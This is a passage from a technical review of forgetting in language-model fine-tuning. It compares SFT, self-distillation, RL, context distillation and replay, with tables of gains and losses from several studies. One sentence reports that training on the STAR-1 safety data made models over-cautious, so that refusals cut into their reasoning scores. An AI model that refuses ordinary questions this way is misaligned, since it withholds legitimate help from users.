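For instance, if the student starts to call the wrong tool, the teacher, which has been shown the right call, gives that call a higher probability at that point. The student so gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The paper derives the method with reverse KL, but its experiments used forward KL at each position because it worked better.

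Step 5 updates the teacher slowly because a teacher with fixed weights gave stable training but worse results, while using the current student as the teacher made training unstable. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models the teacher as a mixture of old and new behaviour, in which the demonstration shifts probability from the old to the new.

The teacher has to be good at the task without being too different from the student. On tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of examples alone and all of them with the relevant demonstration in its prompt. Its outputs with the demonstration were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT. The next table gives gains on three new tasks and average losses on six older tests:

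| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.1 | 12.1 | 38.1 | 1.0 |
| Tool calls | 20.3 | 9.5 | 27.7 | 0.1 |
| Medicine | 5.4 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

SDFT also let one model learn all three tasks in turn without losing the earlier ones. Training on answers written by the same teacher, instead of by the student, gave better results on tool calls than ordinary SFT but worse results than SDFT. The student's on-policy text therefore improved learning beyond what the teacher's knowledge provided.

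SDFT depends on how well a model uses examples. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as much time as SFT. Some student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", although their prompts contained no text to refer to. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training largely prevented this.

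### SFT with a lower learning rate

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tried several learning rates and batch sizes but selected every checkpoint by its new-task score alone. Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-call experiment with the same model and data:

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool calls (%) | Six older tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| SFT | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
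| SFT | $10^{-5}$ | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| SDFT | $10^{-5}$ | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

These are the two SFT models mentioned earlier, which differed by 1.03 points on tool calls and 9.27 on the older tests. SDFT still beat the second SFT model by about a point on each measure. Joshi and colleagues also trained a model on chemistry and then on tool calls. With just a lower learning rate and a smaller batch for the second task, SFT preserved chemistry performance about as well as SDFT did.

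They then tried the same learning rates and batch sizes for both methods and selected the models with the highest joint utility, measuring loss on all nine older abilities.

| New task | Method | Gain | Loss | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| Tool calls | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Law exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
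| | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 |

The methods were about equal on chemistry and tool calls, especially given that SDFT had twice as many configurations to choose from. SDFT was clearly better on the law exam. Both methods lowered the instruction-following score by about 23 points, but SFT also lowered the mathematics score by 19 points, compared with 2 for SDFT. When the average loss was limited to three points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the law exam and SFT gained 7.3. The pattern was similar in a 14-billion-weight model, where SFT gained 19.9 points on the law exam and lost 5.3 elsewhere, while SDFT gained 24.6 and lost 3.0.

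SDFT was also less sensitive to the learning rate, but the highest rates still caused severe forgetting. On the law exam, choosing the SDFT model by its new-task score alone increased the gain by 0.1 points and the loss by 3.1 points.

Joshi and colleagues also reran four of the comparisons between SFT and GRPO from *Retaining by Doing*. "Original SFT" below uses the learning rates in that study's released code, and "gentler SFT" uses lower rates and smaller batches. Each cell gives gain and loss.

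| Model and new task | Original SFT | Gentler SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Gentler training removed at least four-fifths of SFT's forgetting in every case, and on general knowledge it also increased the gain on the new task. But GRPO still had the higher joint utility in three of the four comparisons, even without similar tuning. RL therefore seems to keep an advantage, though a much smaller one than in the original figures.

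These results agree with Lin and colleagues' finding that a smaller learning rate can protect general abilities while reaching a similar score on the new task. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026), mild SFT raised a 0.6-billion-weight model's score on school mathematics from 44.8% to 51.2% with no average loss on two older tests. Aggressive SFT lowered the mathematics score to 42.0%, and the model lost 6.4 points on the older tests.

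### Whether the settings explain the disagreement

The studies differ in which SFT settings they tried and in how they chose among the results:

| Study | SFT learning rates | Batch sizes | How it compared models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL's Razor* | $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ | 16 to 128 | Best trade-offs between new and old scores |
| *Retaining by Doing* | Mostly one per model | 64 or 128 | Fixed settings |
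| SDFT | $5\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ | 16 to 64 | Highest new-task score |
| Joshi and colleagues | $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 16 to 64 | Joint utility, among other rules |

The SDFT study's rule for selecting hyperparameters explains much of the gap. Its search included the learning rate and batch size that worked well for Joshi and colleagues on tool calls, but it chose the settings with the highest new-task score, regardless of forgetting. The rule may not explain the whole gap, because Joshi and colleagues could not fully reproduce the reported amount of SFT forgetting even when they used the same rule, and they don't know why.

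The learning rate is the likely cause in *Retaining by Doing*. The paper gives $5\times10^{-6}$ as the rate for its larger models, but Joshi and colleagues found $5\times10^{-5}$ in the released training script for the 8-billion-weight Llama. The published results fit the script's rate better. Chen and colleagues reported that this model lost 27.8 points when it learned to follow instructions. In the reruns, it lost 25.9 points at the higher rate and 1.6 at the lower rate with a smaller batch.

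Neither explanation accounts for the result in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues included low learning rates and small batches, and they compared the best trade-offs each method could reach instead of the models with the highest new-task scores. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun this comparison, and none of their main experiments used the 3-billion-weight model, so their results do not refute the finding that RL had the better trade-off in that model.

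The two studies do conflict on SFT alone. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the 7- and 14-billion-weight Qwen models on chemistry with SFT, and report that all sizes lost substantial older abilities when they reached high accuracy. Joshi and colleagues report that the same 7-billion-weight model gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4, with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, both within the range that *RL's Razor* lists for its language-model experiments. The studies used separately generated demonstrations and somewhat different learning-rate schedules, but neither difference obviously accounts for such a large gap. Running SFT and GRPO on the 3- and 7-billion-weight models with the same demonstrations and older tests would help to resolve the conflict.

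The KL law may still be right even if SFT forgets much less than people thought. A lower learning rate could reduce forgetting by keeping the model's outputs closer to the original's, though Joshi and colleagues did not measure this. The KL divergence on new-task prompts could also be the early warning sign they failed to find, since measuring it requires no tests of older abilities. That would need checking first, because the correlation in *Retaining by Doing* was weak. Nie also found that a different measure of drift, based on the words in the models' answers, was almost identical for aggressive SFT and for RL, although RL lowered scores on the older tests by only 0.2 points.

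### When SDFT learns too little

In the experiments of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot less. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that this does not hold for every model. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using the same learning rate for every method on a given model. On tool calls, SDFT scored lower than SFT in three of the four models. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 52.6% to 35.1%, while SFT raised it to 66.0%. SDFT might have done better with a learning rate chosen for it.

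The difference was larger when the models had to learn facts from recent news:

| Model | New facts, SFT (%) | New facts, SDFT (%) | Loss, SFT | Loss, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.8 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.5 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.3 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

Training with SDFT caused less forgetting, but the model had barely learned the facts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student model with no knowledge of a subject writes wrong answers, and that the teacher's probabilities are a poor training signal once an answer has gone wrong.

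SDFT did much better on new facts in the original study, which used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for SFT. On questions that required the facts only indirectly, it scored 98% and SFT 80%. But the teacher's prompt contained the whole article as well as the answer. With only the article, the student's accuracy fell to 75%, and with only the answer it was lower still. The teacher that Zhu and colleagues describe sees only the correct answer, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

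An off-policy version of SDFT trains the student on the demonstration's text, but still has it match the probabilities of a teacher that has seen the answer. This version learned the new facts about as well as SFT, but reduced forgetting only slightly in two of the three models and not at all in the third. The teacher's probabilities alone therefore gave little protection. SDFT must have forgotten less because it trained on the student's own text, because it learned less, or both.

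### Which method to try first

If demonstrations are available, SFT with a low learning rate and small batches is a sensible first run because it takes little computing and often works. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the best SFT learning rates were $3\times10^{-5}$ for chemistry and $2\times10^{-5}$ for tool calls, with batches of 16. If every SFT model with a useful gain also loses too much of its earlier ability, as on the law exam, SDFT may be worth the extra computing. SDFT is more promising if the model does the task well with a demonstration in its prompt, which is easy to check before training. RL is an option if a program can score the answers and the model already gets some of them right.

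Another option is to make the demonstrations more on-policy before training, then use ordinary SFT. Karan and colleagues start with an expert's answer and repeatedly propose rewrites that preserve its information, accepting or rejecting each one partly according to how likely the original model would be to write it. This gradually moves the text towards the ideal target in the example with answers A and B, and they prove that in theory no step increases the KL divergence from the original model. They report that SFT on the rewritten answers often learned more and forgot less than strong on-policy methods, including self-distillation.

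## Distilling from a teacher model

SFT and RL differ in the source of the text, the objective and the reward, so it is hard to tell from comparing them which difference protects old abilities. Distillation allows a cleaner test because the same teacher can correct text from any source. Distillation is also now a common way to train models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers, which gave it feedback on every token it wrote. Qwen3's developers found that distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of RL.

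### Three separate choices

The distillation loss leaves open the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence. The learning rate is a third choice, which determines how far each correction moves the weights. The direction of the KL determines how strongly each disagreement between student and teacher counts. To show how, Piskorz and colleagues derive the slope of each divergence with respect to the student's logit for a token $v$:

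$$\text{forward KL: } \pi_S(v) - \pi_T(v) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL: } \pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - \text{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)\right]$$

Training raises a logit where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive. In the earlier example, the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, while the narrow student gives them 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, neglecting the second token. The slope for that token is −0.47 with forward KL but only −0.08 with reverse KL, because reverse KL multiplies the correction by the student's probability for the token, which is only 0.02. Reverse KL can therefore be slow to teach a student outputs it rarely produces.

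The even student gives each token a third, far more than the teacher gives the last one. For that token, the slope is 0.31 with forward KL and 0.71 with reverse KL. If the teacher gave it a probability of one in a million and split the rest evenly, the forward slope would rise only to 0.33, but the reverse slope would rise to 2.9. The forward slope can never exceed 1, but the reverse slope has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability can dominate a reverse KL update. Piskorz and colleagues therefore expected the source of the text to matter more with reverse KL.

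### Varying one choice at a time

In the main experiment, the students were copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown with three numbers. Piskorz and colleagues trained a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher for each task, then kept its weights fixed. The students trained for 150 steps on their own text or the teacher's, with forward or reverse KL, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ or $5\times10^{-5}$. The researchers ran every combination three times. To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on seven benchmarks unrelated to the tasks, covering general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following, coding, emotional understanding, social bias and toxic language.

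The best average accuracy on the new tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Accuracy was 71–73% with forward KL for both sources of text and both learning rates, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

Forgetting depended almost entirely on the learning rate. Regardless of who wrote the text, the average on the seven benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher rate. With forward KL, the higher rate caused a lot of forgetting without improving average accuracy on the new tasks.

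Averages over three tasks hide some variation. These are the accuracies on medical questions, in per cent:

| KL direction | Who wrote the text | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Student | 67.0 | 55.7 |
| Forward | Teacher | 68.2 | 62.8 |
| Reverse | Student | 69.3 | 59.3 |
| Reverse | Teacher | 5.7 | 46.0 |

Reverse KL on the teacher's text nearly failed at the lower rate, although the three runs varied widely. Reverse KL works much better when the student writes the text, as expected from the slopes.

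In a finer sweep on Countdown, with learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $6\times10^{-5}$, forgetting rose with the learning rate. Students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than the on-policy students in nearly every comparison, the opposite of what the on-policy hypothesis predicts. Most of the forgetting in the main runs happened within the first 50 steps. At the higher learning rate, scores for general knowledge, coding, instruction following and emotional understanding fell most, while truthfulness and social bias scores improved slightly in most runs.

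Piskorz and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student. Scores on the older benchmarks rose at the lower learning rate and fell at the higher one. Training on the teacher's text never caused more forgetting than training on the student's own text.

The researchers normally capped the size of each gradient. Removing the cap made reverse KL much worse at Countdown, but forgetting still depended on the learning rate. They suggest this is because, with the Adam optimiser, a sudden large gradient mainly shrinks the updates that follow, so the student learns less without necessarily forgetting more.

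These results agree with Joshi and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate removes most of SFT's forgetting. They are strong evidence that on-policy text alone does not protect old abilities. However, the students had at most 1.5 billion weights, the teachers came from the same model families as the students, and answers in the main experiment were only about 100 tokens long.

### Where on-policy text helped

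Training on on-policy text improved performance on harder problems. When Piskorz and colleagues gave the Countdown students four numbers instead of three, those that had trained on their own text scored 10–15% higher, whichever KL direction was used. But this advantage did not reliably last through further training. After 300 steps of RL on four-number problems, the best models had trained on the teacher's text, although some of them had started near 0%.

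On-policy text may also help with longer answers. In an experiment with mathematics solutions averaging 622 tokens, the best student trained on its own text with reverse KL and the lower learning rate. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers ran each combination once and used the test itself to select the best checkpoint. The higher learning rate again caused most of the forgetting, lowering the average score on older benchmarks from about 41% to 34–36%.

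A teacher can also pass on unwanted behavior. When Piskorz and colleagues instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish, the students mostly started answering in Spanish too. Only students trained on their own text with reverse KL largely kept to English. The researchers suggest that a teacher given English text still tends to predict more English, whatever its instructions, and that reverse KL lets the student keep to those English continuations.

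### When teacher and student do not match

Distillation may affect a student differently when its teacher comes from another model family. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used SFT to train two students on the same 40,000 correct mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B-Base got worse on many tasks outside mathematics but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, got worse across the board.

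Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating an answer as the choice of a strategy followed by its execution. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training questions and keeps the model's original preferences among them. SFT strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations. With enough training, the probabilities of the other strategies fall to zero, including on other questions that the model represents in a similar way. For example, learning from a teacher that solves everything with algebra could make a student stop using exhaustive search, which the student may need for programming. A Qwen student probably shares more strategies with a Qwen teacher than with a teacher from another model family, so it has fewer to lose.

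The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the Gemma student was already instruction-tuned and the Qwen student was a base model. Gemma may have had more to lose, since skills from instruction tuning and other post-training are particularly fragile. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) compared seven abilities in four models. The more post-training had improved an ability, the more later fine-tuning damaged it, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth.

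The two students also differed when Cheng and colleagues trained them without a teacher, using RL on mathematics problems. The students' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Training both students on solutions from a Gemma teacher as well would show how much the match between teacher and student matters. The SFT learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, the rate at which Piskorz and colleagues saw heavy forgetting, so a lower rate might have reduced the damage to both students.

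A poor match between teacher and student can also prevent the student from learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation works only if the two have compatible reasoning patterns. The teacher must also offer something the student has not seen in training, which the teacher's higher score does not guarantee.

### Teaching small models to reason

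Developers often try to pass on reasoning by fine-tuning a small model on long solutions from a strong one. LIMO, a set of 817 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, can improve models with 32 billion weights. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MetaGDPO*, used it to train three smaller models with SFT. The table gives average scores in per cent before and after training:

| Student | Mathematics | General reasoning | Safety |
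|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2 → 70.6 | 72.1 → 63.8 | 83.9 → 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 68.6 → 61.0 | 51.7 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 60.0 → 56.1 | 53.5 → 50.1 | 57.8 → 58.2 |

All three models got worse at mathematics, the subject they had trained on. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, fell from 72.7% to 56.7%. The models could already reason at length, so training on a few hundred solutions in another style may have disrupted their reasoning more than it improved it.

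Distilling safety into Qwen3-8B with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples, raised its safety score from 83.9% to 96.4%. But its general reasoning score fell from 72.1% to 41.5%, and its score on common-sense questions fell from 77.9% to 30.4%. Zhang and colleagues say that STAR-1 often made models over-cautious, so some of this fall may be due to refusals rather than lost knowledge.

Their own method, MetaGDPO, changes both the data and the training. They selected 5,000 questions in mathematics, general reasoning and safety, including some that test what small models already do well. A large model wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers ranked them by correctness, format and brevity. The student learns to prefer each answer to the one ranked just below it. The loss measures this preference by how much the student has raised each answer's probability relative to the original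 model's, which discourages the student from drifting far from that model.

With this method, all three students finished slightly above their starting averages in mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Qwen3-8B, for example, reached 80.1%, 76.8% and 84.4%. The training data probably explain much of the improvement in general reasoning, because some of the questions came from the training sets of MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two of the three general tests. Since the students had trained on similar questions, their scores do not show how well the method preserves abilities missing from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to LIMO alone, mathematics scores still fell slightly, but less than with SFT.

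### Learning to answer without the document

A model can often answer a question correctly if the relevant document is in its prompt. Context distillation trains the model to answer the same way without the document. The teacher is the original model, $\pi_{\theta_0}$, with the document $d$ placed before the question $q$, while the student sees only the question:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid d, q)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

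SDFT works in much the same way, with a demonstration in place of the document.

An organisation with a large collection of documents may not have questions to go with them. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore designed Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), which needs only the documents. It selects five sentences from each document. The teacher receives each sentence with all the preceding text, while the student receives only the sentence. Training uses forward KL to bring the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

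Suppose an article begins by reporting that Ana Ruiz now runs a company called Velo, and a later sentence starts "Velo's chief executive, Ana". After "chief executive", the teacher gives "Ana" a high probability because the opening is in its context. The student has to learn to do the same without the opening. Neither model has to generate text, and one forward pass through each model is enough to compute the loss for all five sentences.

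The researchers tested DiSC on 5,000 invented news articles, with 500 multiple-choice questions about the new facts. They tried ten learning rates for each method and selected the checkpoint that learned the most without losing more than about five points on any of three older tests, which covered instruction following, mathematics and code. The loss in the table is the average fall across these three tests.

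| Model | Fine-tuning gain | Fine-tuning loss | DiSC gain | DiSC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.8 | 1.8 | 28.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.8 | 1.2 | 24.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 12.1 | 1.2 | 15.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 1.1 | 21.1 | 2.0 |

Every model learned more with DiSC than with ordinary fine-tuning, but three of the four also forgot more. DiSC still had the higher joint utility in all four, for example 25.1 against 19.0 in Qwen2.5-7B. Its main benefit here is therefore letting a model learn more within a given limit on forgetting. The largest single losses were 6.1 points in instruction following for Llama and 5.5 in mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B, slightly over the intended limit.

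Fine-tuning caused much more forgetting when the researchers chose the learning rate by the new-fact score alone. Qwen2.5-7B then gained 25.4 points on that score, but lost 14.9 in instruction following, 25.4 in mathematics and 9.2 in code. Training at the same rate on documents that the model had rephrased in its own words lowered instruction following by 16.8 points, so making the text more on-policy did not protect that ability. DiSC was less sensitive to the learning rate. At the highest of five rates compared, it caused about half as much forgetting in instruction following as fine-tuning and taught the model more.

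On biomedical documents, DiSC beat fine-tuning by 8.7 and 6.7 points for the two Qwen2.5 models, but by about one point for the other two. The test had only 209 questions, so differences of one point could easily be due to chance. Padmanabhan and colleagues also checked whether the KL divergence from the original model predicted forgetting in instruction following and mathematics. Higher divergence was associated with more forgetting after training on the news articles, but usually with less forgetting after training on the biomedical documents. Each correlation is based on only six runs, so this is weak evidence against the KL law.

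### Repairing a model after domain training

Distillation can also restore abilities that domain training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes an attempt to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the documents, then tried to restore its earlier behaviour by using the original model as the teacher.

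In the repair stage, the student answers ordinary chat prompts and the teacher scores each token of the answer. The token's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's, so the reward is negative when the teacher gives the token a lower probability than the student does. The average reward over tokens sampled from the student is the negative of the reverse KL divergence.

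Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this scoring with a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the student does the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding tokens.

Yiran, in notes on the experiment, lists these scores in per cent:

| Training | Internal questions | Instruction following |
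|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

The chat data consisted of public prompts paired with Qwen3-8B's own answers. Adding it prevented most of the loss in instruction following, but the model learned less from the documents. Distillation then recovered four of the remaining six points.

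The score on internal questions also rose from 36% to 41%, although the teacher had never seen the documents and scored only 18%, so the teacher can't have supplied the additional correct answers. The student may already have known them but failed to use them, as in other cases of suppressed knowledge, or the increase may be noise. The table does not show whether distillation could have repaired the 40-point loss after training on documents alone, or how distillation compares with other repairs. In Liu and colleagues' later tests, SFT and replay often restored as much as self-distillation did.

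### A theory of self-distillation without forgetting

If on-policy text gives no protection in ordinary distillation, something else must explain why self-distillation often causes little forgetting. Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, propose that self-distillation makes fewer changes. They represent reasoning as a walk through a graph in which each node is a state of the argument, such as an equation, and similar states form clusters. Moves within a cluster are routine, like rearranging an equation, while moves between clusters are difficult. The model solves a task when it reaches the right final cluster.

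SFT trains the model on a complete correct path, so it changes the probabilities at every node on that path. In this theory's version of self-distillation, the student takes its own path, and the teacher is the same model with a hint that lists only the difficult steps of a correct path. Uemura and Suzuki prove that this training changes only the probabilities of moves out of the nodes named in the hint.

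They prove that, with high probability over the training run, self-distillation on later tasks does not lower the probability of the difficult steps the model learned for an earlier task. Their analysis also shows that if the old and new tasks have overlapping inputs, SFT on the new task makes the old solution paths that conflict with it gradually lose their probability. For example, if ten equally likely paths solve the old task and six of them conflict with the new one, the success rate on the old task eventually falls to 40% or less.

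The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. When two tasks with overlapping inputs share a node, the correct difficult step from that node must be the same for both. Tasks can therefore conflict only over routine moves, which this kind of self-distillation never changes. The model must also be good at routine reasoning from the start and give every difficult step a small but non-zero probability. The guarantee also assumes that each move has its own weights, so changing one move cannot disturb the others. In a real language model, many abilities share the same weights, and French's explanation of forgetting starts from this sharing.

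Changing the model less also has drawbacks. Self-distillation leaves the original model's errors in routine reasoning uncorrected, while SFT can correct them and bring the success rate on a single task close to 100%. If the student rarely reaches part of the graph during training, it may also fail when it has to continue from there, even though it does well from the usual starting point.

The researchers tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then probability. Over four runs, self-distillation preserved its algebra performance and SFT did not. But the self-distillation was unusually restrained, because the hint changed the teacher's probabilities only where the student had gone wrong, and the researchers capped the change at 0.1 nats. This result may not apply to SDFT, whose teacher sees a whole demonstration and can change its prediction at any token.

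Uemura and Suzuki's theory is compatible with the results of Piskorz and colleagues, whose teachers could correct every token, so the students could forget a lot even when trained on their own text. If the theory is right, a teacher whose hints change only a few predictions should cause less forgetting than one whose hints change many, even at the same learning rate.

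## Protecting old abilities during training

The methods described so far protect old abilities indirectly, through the source of the training text, the choice of teacher or the learning rate. Training can also include a separate safeguard. If a lower learning rate isn't enough, the easiest one to try next is replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. Others penalise changes to the model or limit which weights can change.

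### How much old text replay needs

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on text from 12 domains, including scientific papers, emails and computer code. Pretraining text made up between 0% and 5% of the mix. They stopped each run where the loss on held-out new text was lowest, and measured forgetting as the rise in the loss on pretraining text. One formula predicted the loss after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

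$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$D$ is the number of tokens of new text, $N$ is the number of weights, and $p$ is the fraction of pretraining text in the mix. The researchers fitted the constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each domain. Forgetting grows with $D$ because a model with more new text trains for longer before it overfits. Larger models forget less, and replay has the same effect in the formula as making the model $1+Bp$ times larger. Replay doesn't reduce $E$, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. The researchers attribute $E$ to fine-tuning at a constant learning rate higher than the rate at which pretraining ended.

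For scientific papers, $A$ is 1,523, $B$ is 544, $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $\beta$ is 0.30. If the smallest model trains on 30 million tokens of papers without replay, the middle term is about 0.62. A 1% share of old text divides it by $(1+5.44)^{0.74}$, or about 4, which leaves 0.16. The same calculation for two other domains, with $E$ included, gives these predicted rises in the loss on pretraining text:

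| New text | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Replay helps most when the new text is very different from the old, and it matters less for larger models. For the largest model trained on papers, the predicted rise is only 0.11 without replay and 0.07 with it. Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay "prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set". This is too strong for some domains, since the formula predicts that about two-thirds of the small rise on Wikipedia would remain.

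Replay had little effect on the loss on new text. A small share of old text sometimes lowered it by reducing overfitting, while too large a share raised it. With replay, training took more steps to reach its best checkpoint, but in one example the model had read only about 600,000 tokens of old text by then. Repeating a small stock of old text many times worked less well, because the model overfitted to that text too. Replay may also help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a result by Kotha and Liang in which replay made training up to 2.06 times as data-efficient.

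These models had no instruction tuning, and a low loss on web text doesn't show that a model can still follow instructions. Protecting such skills may require more replay and interfere more with learning the new material. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, for example, mixing in chat data made the model learn less from the company's documents.

### Replay without the old data

Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, but a language model can write a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, save a copy of the model before fine-tuning and sample text from it. They then train on

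$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The replay loss can be the ordinary next-token loss on the old text. It can also be the forward KL divergence between the saved copy's probabilities and the current model's. On text from the saved copy, the two are equivalent on average, as in distillation, but the KL version is less noisy because it uses every token's probability.

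In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, reverse their digits, sort their digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Ordinary training erased its ability to do each earlier task, but with self-generated replay it could still do them all. The researchers then trained a model with 205 million weights on web text and fine-tuned it on mathematics. Replay with the KL loss caused the least forgetting, and the model's own text limited forgetting as well as real pretraining text did.

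They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. They generated replay text by giving this instruction-tuned model only the marker that opens a document. It generated text like that used in pretraining, such as the title of a medical trial, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. Replaying this text with the KL loss almost eliminated forgetting. Text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3, worked equally well with the KL loss, but with the next-token loss it caused more forgetting than no replay. This is probably because the next-token loss trains the model to imitate unfamiliar text, while the KL loss only penalises changes in its predictions.

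The researchers measured forgetting in Llama on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Such tests can miss serious damage, as MMLU did in Shi and colleagues' models, so the result doesn't show that Llama could still hold a conversation or follow detailed instructions, skills that the replayed documents didn't train. The recipe in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) covers those skills more directly. It mixes in some of the original instruction data for Jupiter-N's base model, Nemotron 3 Super, and examples generated by that model before fine-tuning.

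### When a model has no room left

Replay can't fully protect a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, which is 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million weights. They trained models of that size for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned them on Spanish while trying to preserve their English.

A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. With a KL penalty strong enough to protect English, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss in Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

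This is another possible explanation for catastrophic overtraining, besides the two from Springer and Rofin. A storage limit isn't the only cause, though, because among models of the same size with the same loss after pretraining, those pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less. It is also unclear how much the limit matters in practice, because most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights. But developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so the limit could affect models people use.

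Replay can speed up training for models with spare capacity. Marek and colleagues found that replay prevented most of the forgetting that high learning rates normally cause, so they could use a high rate and finish sooner. Training on the old text adds some computation. By default, they replayed one old sequence for every four new ones.

### Penalising changes to the model

An older safeguard, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), keeps a model close to its old weights, especially those that matter most for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The training loss is

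$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

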